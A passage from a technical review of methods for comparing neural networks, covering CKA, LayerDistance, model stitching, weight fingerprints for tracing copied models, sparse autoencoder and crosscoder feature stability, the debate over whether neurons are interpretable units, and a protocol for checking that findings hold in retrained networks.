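| Above 0.75 | 2 |

The MinHash shortcut worked well for matching, giving 28 of the 32 neurons the same partner as exact distances did. However, the published average distances, 0.1696 for MinHash and 0.1560 for the exact version, don't match the 32 distances that Kutomanov lists, which average 0.180 and 0.183.

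Kutomanov gives no score for unrelated or untrained layers, so it is hard to judge whether any of these averages is low. A rough calculation suggests that two untrained layers would score about 0.2. Untrained neurons usually have a bias of zero, so with two inputs each is active on one side of a line through the origin. Two neurons whose weight vectors are an angle θ apart have a Jaccard distance of about 2θ/(π + θ). With 32 random directions in each layer, the best matching leaves partners roughly 20 degrees apart, which gives a distance of 0.2. If this estimate is right, the trained layers were hardly more alike than two untrained layers would be.

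The chance level also depends on the number of inputs. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the same formula gives a chance level of about 0.67. A score of 0.4 would be poor for a layer with two inputs but much better than chance for a layer with 500. Anyone using LayerDistance should also report its value for untrained layers of the same size.

The result also depends on the choice of sample. The ellipse covers only about 9% of the square, so for most of the points the correct output is just "outside". For deeper layers, the sample should consist of inputs to the whole network, because feeding the same vector directly into two second layers would be meaningless if the first layers list their neurons in different orders.

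LayerDistance doesn't depend on outgoing weights. Changing the signs of both outgoing weights in the two-neuron network from the first section gives −2·ReLU(x − 1) − 3·ReLU(−x + 2). Its LayerDistance from the original is zero, even though every output has the opposite sign. LayerDistance also doesn't depend on how strongly a neuron responds, and if one layer is wider than the other, the average excludes the wider layer's unmatched neurons.

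LayerDistance also needs a second network, so it does not give a single network a standard form. Its matching step resembles Ainsworth and colleagues' activation matching, but has not been tested for merging networks or for checking whether findings hold in retrained networks.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers without matching their neurons. Both networks process the same n inputs. The matrix X has one row for each input and one column for each neuron in the first network's layer, and Y is the equivalent matrix for the second network. After subtracting the mean of each column,

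CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. XᵀY contains the covariance of every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other, multiplied by n. The score runs from 0 to 1. The same number comes from comparing XXᵀ with YYᵀ, two tables that record how similarly each layer responds to each pair of inputs. The layers can therefore have different widths.

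*AttnDiff* (2026) proves that reordering a layer's neurons, rotating its activations or multiplying them all by one positive number does not change CKA. CKA can therefore compare two residual streams that differ by a rotation without Procrustes alignment. But rescaling individual neurons does change CKA, even though this is a symmetry of ReLU networks. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, point out that rescaling features and compensating in later layers can change a layer's similarity to others while the output stays the same.

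The formula gives misleading scores in several simple cases. Let u, v and w be uncorrelated signals with equal variance:

| First layer | Second layer | CKA | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, v | 10u, v | 0.71 | The networks can have the same function |
| 10u, v | 10u, w | 0.9999 | One strong shared signal hides the unrelated weak ones |
| u | −u | 1 | The responses have opposite signs |
| 4,096 random numbers per input | 4,096 other random numbers per input | 0.80 with 1,000 inputs | There are too few inputs |

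*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that CKA is insensitive to sign in layers with a single feature. The last row follows from the formula. For two layers of p independent random features and n inputs, the expected score is about p/(p + n), so it falls to 0.04 with 100,000 inputs. One check is to shuffle the rows of one matrix so that the inputs no longer correspond, then calculate CKA again. If the score barely falls, it did not come from similar responses to the same inputs.

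The second row matters most for interpretability. CKA gives far more weight to signals with high variance, so two networks can score almost 1 even if a weak feature of interest exists in only one of them. Canonical correlation analysis, which Horoi and colleagues use for alignment, avoids this bias because rescaling a neuron doesn't affect it. But it weights a barely active direction as heavily as a dominant one, so noise can influence the result. SVCCA, a variant that Lin and colleagues use as a baseline, first discards the weakest directions, keeping those that explain 99% of the variance.

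### Stitching and relative representations

Model stitching tests whether one network can work with another's activations. The user takes the first part of network A, up to layer s, and the last part of network B, after layer t, and joins them with a small trainable adapter S:

f(x) = B_after t(S(A_up to s(x)))

Both networks stay frozen while the adapter learns to make the combined network perform the task. The stitching penalty is the accuracy of the original network B minus that of the combined network. If B alone is right 95% of the time and the combined network is right 93% of the time, the penalty is 2 points. An adapter that can apply any matrix cancels reorderings, rotations and rescalings, so the user does not have to align the networks first.

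A small penalty shows that A's activations contain the information the rest of B needs, but not that B normally represents it in the same way. The category can be read from the last hidden layer of any accurate classifier, so an adapter could turn that layer's activations into whatever pattern makes B output the category, even if B never produces that pattern itself. In 2025, Balogh and Jelasity contrasted training the adapter on the task with direct matching, in which the adapter learns to reproduce B's own activations. Direct matching is better for testing whether the representations are similar, while training on the task is better for testing whether the parts can work together.

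Relative representations make the adapter unnecessary by giving activations a standard coordinate system. Moschella and colleagues proposed them in 2022 and used them to join separately trained network parts without further training. All the networks use the same list of inputs, called anchors. Each network then represents any other input by the cosine similarities between that input's activation vector and each anchor's. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths.

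In the example below, network B's activations are network A's after a quarter turn and a doubling in length:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Activations for anchor 2 | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Activations for a new input | (0.6, 0.8) | (−1.6, 1.2) |
| Relative representation of the new input | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The number of anchors fixes the number of coordinates, so networks of different designs and widths can share the same coordinate system. As with a canonical form, each network can compute its coordinates without access to any other. The coordinates also avoid the abrupt jumps that sorting rules cause, because the anchors come in an agreed order and cosine similarity changes smoothly, except near a zero vector. However, the result describes activations, so it provides no weights to store or average.

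Rescaling individual neurons remains a problem. If A's second neuron becomes ten times as strong and the next layer compensates, the new input's coordinates change from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.07, 1.00). Anchors must also be varied enough, because with only one anchor, all inputs at the same angle from it get the same coordinate.

### Tracing a model's origin

Fine-tuning, pruning and storing weights with fewer bits change a model but leave much of its weight structure intact. In *HuRef*, first released in 2023, Zeng, Wang and colleagues observed that once pretraining has converged, the direction of a language model's weight vector hardly changes with further pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or training on human preferences. Someone hiding a copied model could still change the direction by reordering or rotating the weights, so the HuRef fingerprint uses terms that these changes don't affect.

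Attention heads provide terms of this kind. Let the rows of E be the vectors a model uses for a fixed list of tokens, and take the table

E W_QW_Kᵀ Eᵀ.

The product W_QW_Kᵀ already does not depend on the choice of basis inside the head. Rotating the residual stream changes both E and this product, but the two changes cancel in the table if the user has first moved any normalisation scales into the weights.

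*REEF* (2025) instead measures CKA between the activations of the suspect model and the possible original on the same samples. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tested HuRef, REEF and its own method on 48 modified models from six base families. All three identified the correct base model every time. The methods only had to pick the closest base, so the test does not show how often they would wrongly link an unrelated model to one of the six.

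Thakur and Khoury (2026) address false accusations directly in *Training Leaves Traces*. They study residual blocks, which add a correction to a running signal, and multiply each block's outgoing and incoming weights to get M = W_out W_in. Reordering the hidden neurons with a permutation matrix P leaves M unchanged, because W_out Pᵀ P W_in = W_out W_in. Compensated rescalings cancel in the same way.

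Independently trained models turn out to share part of M. Training gives these products a large component along the identity matrix I, regardless of the model's origin. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract it:

R = M − (tr(M)/d)·I,

where tr(M) is the trace of M and d is the width of the running signal. They match the blocks of the two models and average the cosine similarity of their R matrices. On GPT-2 models, the subtraction reduced the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015. The verdict is "related" if the score exceeds the highest score among a set of independent models.

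The method separated relatives from non-relatives perfectly in 52 pairs of small residual networks and 45 pairs of GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters. The relatives included fine-tuned, pruned and quantised versions. Distilled students counted as unrelated and scored near zero, which confirms that the score detects inherited weights rather than imitation. Among public models, the method also correctly identified three descendants of LLaMA-2 and seven independent models with a compatible design.

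Plain cosine similarity between weights did as well as the invariant on small networks that had not been disguised. The invariant is useful when someone has disguised the copy, because direct comparisons of weights then became less reliable or failed. It was also 76 times faster on GPT-2 than the nearest method that still worked on disguised copies.

Three limits affect how much weight a verdict can bear:

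- With n independent models for comparison, the guaranteed false-alarm rate is 1/(n + 1), so seven models guarantee only 12.5%.
- The score is symmetric, so it cannot determine which model came first.
- Rotating the residual stream turns M into a matrix of the form OᵀMO, which can destroy the match unless the user first aligns the two streams.

Singular values avoid the rotation problem, since multiplying a matrix by a rotation on either side leaves them unchanged. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* builds fingerprints from singular values and compares them with CKA. Other methods listed in *Who Built This Model?* (2026) apply CKA to the weights after matching layers, or correlate simple statistics of each layer's weights. A fingerprint that keeps fewer details can still identify a model after more kinds of disguise, but it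 also makes unrelated models harder to tell apart.

Someone who copies a model can also change its architecture. *FNF* (2026) describes weight repackaging, in which a larger model reuses weights from a smaller one, and gives SOLAR-10.7B and Mistral-11B as examples. Most fingerprints assume that both models have the same structure, so they cannot handle these cases. Comparing activations still works, but activations can also be similar for reasons other than copying.

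### Predicting similarity from the weights

Measuring CKA requires running every model on the same inputs. Lin and colleagues trained a network called PARIS to predict CKA scores from weights alone. For each layer of interest, PARIS receives a graph of all the computations leading up to it. The graph omits later weights because they cannot affect that layer's activations. It resembles the input to Boufalis and colleagues' encoder, but represents attention heads by the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O. The prediction therefore stays the same when neurons are reordered or coordinates inside a head are changed.

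The researchers built a collection of 2,000 ResNets and 1,350 Vision Transformers, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They measured the similarity between pairs of layers on 1,000 images, then trained PARIS to predict these measurements. They used half of the models for training, a quarter for validation and the rest for testing. One version of PARIS turns each layer into a vector that can be reused in later comparisons, and the other processes both graphs together.

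In a test with 50 ResNets, predictions from linear CKA, the version defined above, correlated with the measured values at 0.64 for reusable vectors and 0.61 for joint processing. Both did better at predicting whether two layers place the same inputs close together, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.93. These predictions are accurate enough to shortlist candidates, but not to replace a measurement when candidates are close.

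In a test of shortlisting for stitching, each selection method picked five of 20 possible connections between networks before anyone trained an adapter. PARIS's picks led to the lowest stitching penalties of any method with this limit, even though it was not trained on stitching results.

Whether the method saves time depends on the number of comparisons. For 200 layers from different models, the researchers' timings imply:

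| | PARIS, reusable vectors | Direct measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 177 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Each pair | 1.1 milliseconds | 40.5 milliseconds |
| All 19,900 pairs, with preparation | About 200 seconds | About 880 seconds |

PARIS becomes faster than direct measurement after about 2,600 pairs, but the joint version is slower, at 265 milliseconds per pair. These figures exclude training, which took 658 GPU hours for the collection of models and another 5.6 for PARIS with reusable vectors. The design of PARIS also does not guarantee the same prediction after neurons are rescaled, although its predictions stayed fairly accurate in tests with rescaled ResNets.

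### Choosing a measure

A close match means a low value for distances and disagreement, and a high value for the other measures.

| Measure | What it ignores | What a close match shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance after alignment | Symmetries that the alignment undoes | The models have nearly the same weights | Which model came first |
| Output disagreement | Everything inside the networks | The models give the same answers on the tested inputs | Agreement on other inputs, shared weights or the same mechanism |
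| LayerDistance | Neuron order and scale, strength of response, outgoing weights | Matched neurons are active on similar inputs, if the score beats that of untrained layers | That later layers use the neurons in the same way |
| CKA | Neuron order, rotation, overall scale | The layers' strongest signals group the inputs similarly | That individual neurons or weak features match |
| Stitching | Any difference the adapter can undo | One network's activations contain what the other needs for the task | That both networks normally represent it in the same way |
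| Relative representations | Neuron order, rotation, overall scale | Inputs have similar positions relative to the anchors | That individual neurons match |
| Weight fingerprint | The symmetries its invariants cover | The models probably share an ancestor | Which model came first, or that they behave alike |
| Prediction from computation graphs | Neuron order, changes inside attention heads | The layers would probably score as similar if measured | Anything that the predicted measure itself would miss |

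## Choosing neurons or learned features as the units to standardise

Reordering and rescaling neurons can give equivalent networks identical weights, but single neurons may still not be meaningful units to compare. A language model might represent the property "this text mentions a date" in one neuron, or as a direction that combines hundreds of them. A standard order gives researchers a common list of units if individual neurons represent such properties. If combinations do, researchers also need a method for finding them, and the most widely used method can return a different list each time someone trains it.

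### Where a network has built-in axes

An activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special in feed-forward layers. The residual stream has no such axes because it can be rotated.

A special axis can have more than one meaning. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the claim that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions.

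Three features can share two coordinates if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, reading along its direction gives 1, while reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. When the first two features are both present, reading along either of their directions gives 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only if few features are present at once. Spaces with thousands of dimensions can fit far more directions with much less interference.

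Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. For example, a layer of two neurons could represent two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular and there are as many neurons as features, so there is no superposition, but the first neuron still responds to both features.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

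A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few learned feature directions. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature strengths f, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the full set of columns is called the dictionary. In the original version σ is ReLU, and training minimises

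‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m),

where m is the number of features and a larger λ makes fewer of them active. The penalty has a loophole, since halving every strength and doubling every direction leaves the rebuilt vector unchanged but halves the penalty. Developers usually close it by fixing the length of each direction at one. A later design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each input.

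The loss measures how well the dictionary rebuilds the activations, not whether each feature corresponds to something the model uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one feature for each colour and each shape needs six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with one feature for each combination needs nine, but only one is active at a time. If the dictionary has room for nine features, the sparsity penalty favours the combinations, even though colour and shape are the simpler units.

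The seed matters because the loss has many local minima, and different starting weights can lead to different ones. Sorting or matching the features removes differences in their order, but not differences in which features each run learned.

### How many features recur across seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched features one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoder weights and once the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

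By this rule, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Even with nine runs from different seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

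The unmatched features were not all noise. One was described as "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and this description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature assigned as its match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) adds that automatic methods can produce plausible descriptions even in random settings.

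Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that much higher consistency is possible and that researchers should report it routinely. They also match features one to one, but their score is the average absolute cosine similarity between matched decoder directions. Their TopK autoencoders scored about 0.80, which does not mean that 80% of the features recurred. If 60% of the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass a threshold of 0.7.

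| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia 160M | Pythia 160M |
| Activations | Feed-forward output, sixth layer | Residual stream, layer 8 |
| Features | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Result | 42% of features shared | Average similarity of 0.80 |

Scoring probably explains only part of the difference. In one comparison by Song and colleagues, 83% of matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, but their dictionaries were half the size, and they chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU autoencoders than with TopK, even at equal sparsity, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK and a close variant the most consistent of seven designs. Neither design is a safe default, so researchers have to measure the consistency of each dictionary.

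Rare features were the least reliable. In Song and colleagues' dictionaries, the average similarity was 0.51 for the 127 rarest features and 0.96 for the 33 most common. This matters for safety research, where the feature of interest may seldom be active. Matched features with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of their descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 for the closest pairs and 1.7 for the most distant.

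Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem that guarantees a unique dictionary, apart from order and scale. The dictionary must rebuild activations exactly, use at most k active features per input, and always give different activations for different sparse lists of feature values. The data must also cover enough combinations of features. Under the theorem, it is enough to have k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features, which is about 36 quadrillion examples for 16,384 features and k = 2. The guarantee therefore does not apply to real language models, although dictionaries can agree without it. In a test on artificial data with 16 known features, TopK recovered them with an average similarity of 0.97 from 50,000 examples, far fewer than the theorem's formula gives.

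When the dictionaries had 160 entries for 80 known features, they matched the true features well (0.95) but matched each other less well (0.77). The spare entries let each run represent the same feature differently. Runs can therefore disagree because their dictionaries are too large, as well as because they failed to find real features.

### Features that split and combine

Dictionary size changes the units themselves. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones and measured the error in rebuilding the activations. Features that reduced the error supplied something the smaller dictionary lacked, while those that increased it mostly duplicated existing features and had to replace them.

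Features with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary (cosine similarity below 0.7) tended to reduce the error. The second-smallest dictionary had 657 such features out of 1,536. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smallest dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete as well as coarser.

Some features in larger dictionaries were combinations of simpler ones, so a larger dictionary was not simply better. The researchers trained another sparse autoencoder, with 2,304 features, on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and German. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the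 breakdown is far from exact, because the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. That is reasonable advice for exploring one model, but with a standard form, two teams must agree on a size before they can expect the same units, and their choice will be partly arbitrary.

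### Making dictionaries more stable

Some of the instability may be avoidable. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of it to the encoder and decoder being free to become misaligned, and reports that training them to stay aligned makes ReLU and TopK dictionaries significantly more similar across seeds. Groups of features may also be more stable than single features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds that separate runs can recover the same subspace (the set of all combinations of several directions) but learn different directions within it. A comparison could then standardise the subspace without standardising the individual directions.

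Learned features can look more stable than they are when the autoencoders start from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that this was true of all the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, which may explain why other researchers could match their features across layers. *Aligned Training* cites work that attributes the gains of another design, archetypal autoencoders, to a shared starting point. Using an agreed seed is a sensible way to get the same dictionary twice, but the resulting match is not evidence that the features are real.

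A broader finding can hold even when the features are unstable. *PhysSAE* (2026) trained three autoencoders on each of several networks that solve physics equations. Matched features had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable across separately trained networks.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids matching two dictionaries by training one for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder turns their activations, x_A and x_B, into a single list of feature strengths:

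f = σ(W_A x_A + W_B x_B + b)

Separate decoders then rebuild each model's activations from that list, so each feature has one direction in model A and another in model B. The two directions can differ, and so can the models' widths, so researchers don't need to rotate one residual stream to match the other. If a feature's direction has near-zero length in one model, researchers usually take the feature to be specific to the other.

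The usual sparsity penalty can make that conclusion wrong. For each feature, it adds to the loss λ times the feature's strength times the sum of its two direction lengths. Suppose a feature has strength 1, and the best directions without a penalty would have length 1 in A and 0.1 in B. With λ = 0.3, the penalty shortens each by up to 0.15, leaving a length of 0.85 in A and zero in B. The feature looks specific to A, although B also has it.

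The penalty also does not discourage duplicate features. A shared feature with direction lengths of 1 and 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ when its strength is 1. Two separate features, one with a direction only in A and the other only in B, incur λ each and rebuild the activations equally well. A concept common to both models can therefore appear as two features, one specific to each model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues identified both artefacts in 2025. A TopK-style limit reduces them, because it does not penalise length and two separate features take up two of the k places.

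Before calling a feature specific to one model, researchers should check whether it also helps reconstruct the other model's activations and whether a near-duplicate exists. They should also train several crosscoders, because the method does not guarantee a unique shared dictionary.

### The case for reading neurons directly

Learned dictionaries would be unnecessary if neurons were already clear. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that they mostly are, and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. One well-known circuit appeared to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, now points out that no later neuron reads the feature back out of that combination.

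The essay's most direct evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier behind much of the early work. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that they would respond to unrelated things.

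Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These estimates are preliminary, and Cammarata says they depend on what counts as one function and how much weak activations matter. Many apparently odd combinations of functions can be explained by how the neuron changed during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

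The companion study gives firmer measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They set the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents describe neurons in words and tested the descriptions:

- A judge model used them to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
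- Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, in the range where it is strongly active.
- The descriptions helped to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The last two results would be hard to explain if the descriptions were just plausible stories. The first is weaker evidence, because random text is an easy comparison. One neuron in the study responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes, and a description that left out the tornadoes could still pass a test against random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

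Other groups have reached similar conclusions with different methods. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to questions about both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, which otherwise seem unrelated. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used neurons to repeat a case study that had used learned features and got comparable results, although it acknowledges that neurons tend to be less interpretable.

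Linsefors (2026) argues on theoretical grounds, in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, that superposition everywhere in a transformer would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the feed-forward neurons do. If that is right, neurons could be the natural units in feed-forward layers, while the residual stream would still need learned directions.

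### Replies to the Goodfire work

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test kept the loss within the same 2.9% limit and counted how many neurons each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models (those without experts).

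These figures measure how many units someone must read, not how clear each one is, so they do not refute Cammarata's 90%, but they weaken the impression that a few neurons explain each prediction. The original 92.2% also leaves out a shared expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, the Goodfire model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12% if all of them are ranked together.

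Some of the apparent clarity may come from the gate that assigns tokens to experts, because a neuron that receives only similar tokens will look selective whatever it computes. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the gate, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This test has not yet been run on the model that Goodfire studied, whose gate depends less on which token it receives.

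The choice of text matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass safety training, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. Descriptions based on ordinary text might fail there, which matters because safety researchers most want to predict unexpected behaviour.

One objection to using learned directions as units is that a direction may not stand for a single concept. If it did, changing its strength should change only the intensity of that concept. But Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. A dictionary that scales every direction to length one would list this vector as a single unit, without distinguishing its four effects.

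### What follows for a standard form

If neurons are the right units, a standard form for feed-forward layers needs only to fix the neurons' order and, where the activation function allows it, their scale and sign. The sign matters for Cammarata's poles because the sign flip allowed by SwiGLU neurons, which models such as Qwen and Llama use, swaps the positive and negative poles. Two equivalent copies of a model could therefore have opposite entries for "the positive pole of neuron 17" unless a rule fixes the sign.

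Scale also affects sparsity tests. A permitted rescaling can make a SwiGLU neuron's activation ten times as large without changing its contribution to the layer's output. A test that keeps the neurons with the largest raw activations may therefore keep different neurons in two copies of a model that differ only in scaling. Rescaling every neuron beforehand so that its outgoing weight vector has length one, or ranking neurons by activation times the length of that vector, removes this dependence.

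Even if a network's neurons are readable, another training run may not produce the same ones. In the image classifiers described earlier, many neurons had no close counterpart in the other network. This matters less for fine-tuned copies of one model, because neurons usually keep their positions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared base and fine-tuned models neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

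If learned features are the right units, the standard form will vary because the method that finds them gives different results each time. Two teams could train dictionaries on identical Llama 3 weights and share only 30% of their features. The practical remedy is to publish one reference dictionary with the model. This makes results comparable, but a feature found only in that dictionary may still be an accident of its training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore recommends treating a dictionary as one valid approximation among several, and reporting its stability across seeds along with its inactive and duplicate features.

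### Experiments that could settle the choice

Comparisons between neurons and learned features are often unfair because researchers give one kind better descriptions, easier text or more units. A useful experiment would hold these constant and include random directions as a baseline. Repeating it with dictionaries trained from several seeds would show whether the difference between neurons and features is larger than the variation between dictionaries.

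| Experiment | Result that favours neurons | Result that favours learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Describe both kinds of unit by the same procedure and predict their activity on new text, including near misses and unusual prompts | Neurons are at least as predictable | Learned features are clearly more predictable |
| Switch off equal numbers of units and measure the intended effect and the side effects | Neurons change the behaviour with no more side effects | Learned features change it more precisely |
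| Train small networks on data with more known properties than neurons | Neurons cover broader groups of related properties | Unrelated properties share neurons along nearly perpendicular directions |
| Align separately trained networks and count recurring units | More neurons than learned features recur | More learned features recur |

People as well as language models can be the judges in the description test. For example, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons with dictionary features in experiments with human participants.

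Switching units off tests only whether they are necessary for a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also recommends testing sufficiency by activating a unit alone to see whether the behaviour appears, and specificity by checking whether the unit's effects match the proposed concept. For sparse autoencoders, the test should also include the part of the activations that the dictionary does not reconstruct, because the behaviour may depend on it.

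The small-network experiment addresses the disagreement over superposition most directly, because Cammarata and the superposition account predict different results when a network has fewer neurons than properties to represent. The experiment should vary how often the properties occur together, since superposition works best when few are present at once. The result might also differ between feed-forward layers and the residual stream. A standard form would then need to use neurons as the units in one and learned directions in the other.

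## Checking that a finding holds in a retrained network

A finding about one network, such as "neuron 17 detects negation", may not hold in a second network trained the same way. The second network may have no negation neuron, and if it has one, it will almost certainly not be number 17. In GPT-2 language models, only about 1% to 5% of neurons have close counterparts in models trained from other random seeds. Broader findings, such as the kind of algorithm a network uses, tend to recur more often.

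### Four levels of reproduction

Reproducing a finding can mean anything from rerunning the original code to looking for the same mechanism in a different kind of network:

| What changes | What the repetition tests | What a standard form can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: same weights and code | Whether the original team analysed the network correctly | Show that two differently written files hold the same model |
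| Only the seed | Whether the finding depends on chance in training | Help to locate corresponding units, if they exist |
| The data or the size | Whether the finding depends on one dataset or scale | Help with parts that still have the same shape |
| The architecture | Whether the finding depends on one design | Very little, because the weights have no common format |

At the first level, a standard form matters only if someone has rewritten the weights, for example when two versions of TransformerLens load the same model differently. It is most useful at the second level, although aligning each new network to the original is usually safer than sorting neurons. If the architecture changes, researchers have to compare the networks' responses to the same inputs.

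A new random seed is probably the smallest change worth testing. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) chose it for that reason in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, treating the similarity between models that differ only in seed as a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect after larger changes.

*Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property* (Glukhov, 2026) asks authors who compare training runs to state whether "the same" refers to behaviour, internal structure or the training procedure. If it refers to structure, the paper also asks them to publish the rule they used to standardise the weights.

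### A protocol, worked on an invented finding

Suppose a team reports that neuron 17 in the sixth layer of a small language model detects negation. The neuron is active on words such as "not" and "never", and switching it off makes the model worse at continuing negated sentences. To check whether this holds in retrained networks, the team could proceed as follows:

1. Restate the finding without positions or raw activation values: "One neuron tracks negation, and the model relies on it to continue negated sentences."
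2. Fix the tests and pass marks, then train ten networks from new seeds. The original network does not count towards the result, because the team found the neuron there.
3. In each new network, use one set of texts to find the neuron that best tracks negation.
4. On fresh texts, switch that neuron off and measure the damage to negated and ordinary sentences. Compare this with switching off other neurons that are active about as often.
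5. Repeat the search on networks with random weights.
6. Report the share of seeds in which the finding holds, with its uncertainty, and describe the failures.

The first step needs a measure that no parameter symmetry changes. Gurnee and colleagues classify neurons by the share of a neuron's variance that a label explains. If v is the neuron's activation and β is the share of words that are negations, the score is

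1 − [(1 − β)·Var(v on other words) + β·Var(v on negations)] / Var(v).

Suppose 2% of words are negations, and the neuron's activation averages 3 on them and 0 on other words, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group. The variance within each group is 0.09, and the total variance is 0.09 + 0.02 × 0.98 × 3² = 0.266. The score is 1 − 0.09/0.266, or about 0.66. Doubling every activation multiplies both variances by four, so the score stays the same. Flipping the signs doesn't change it either.

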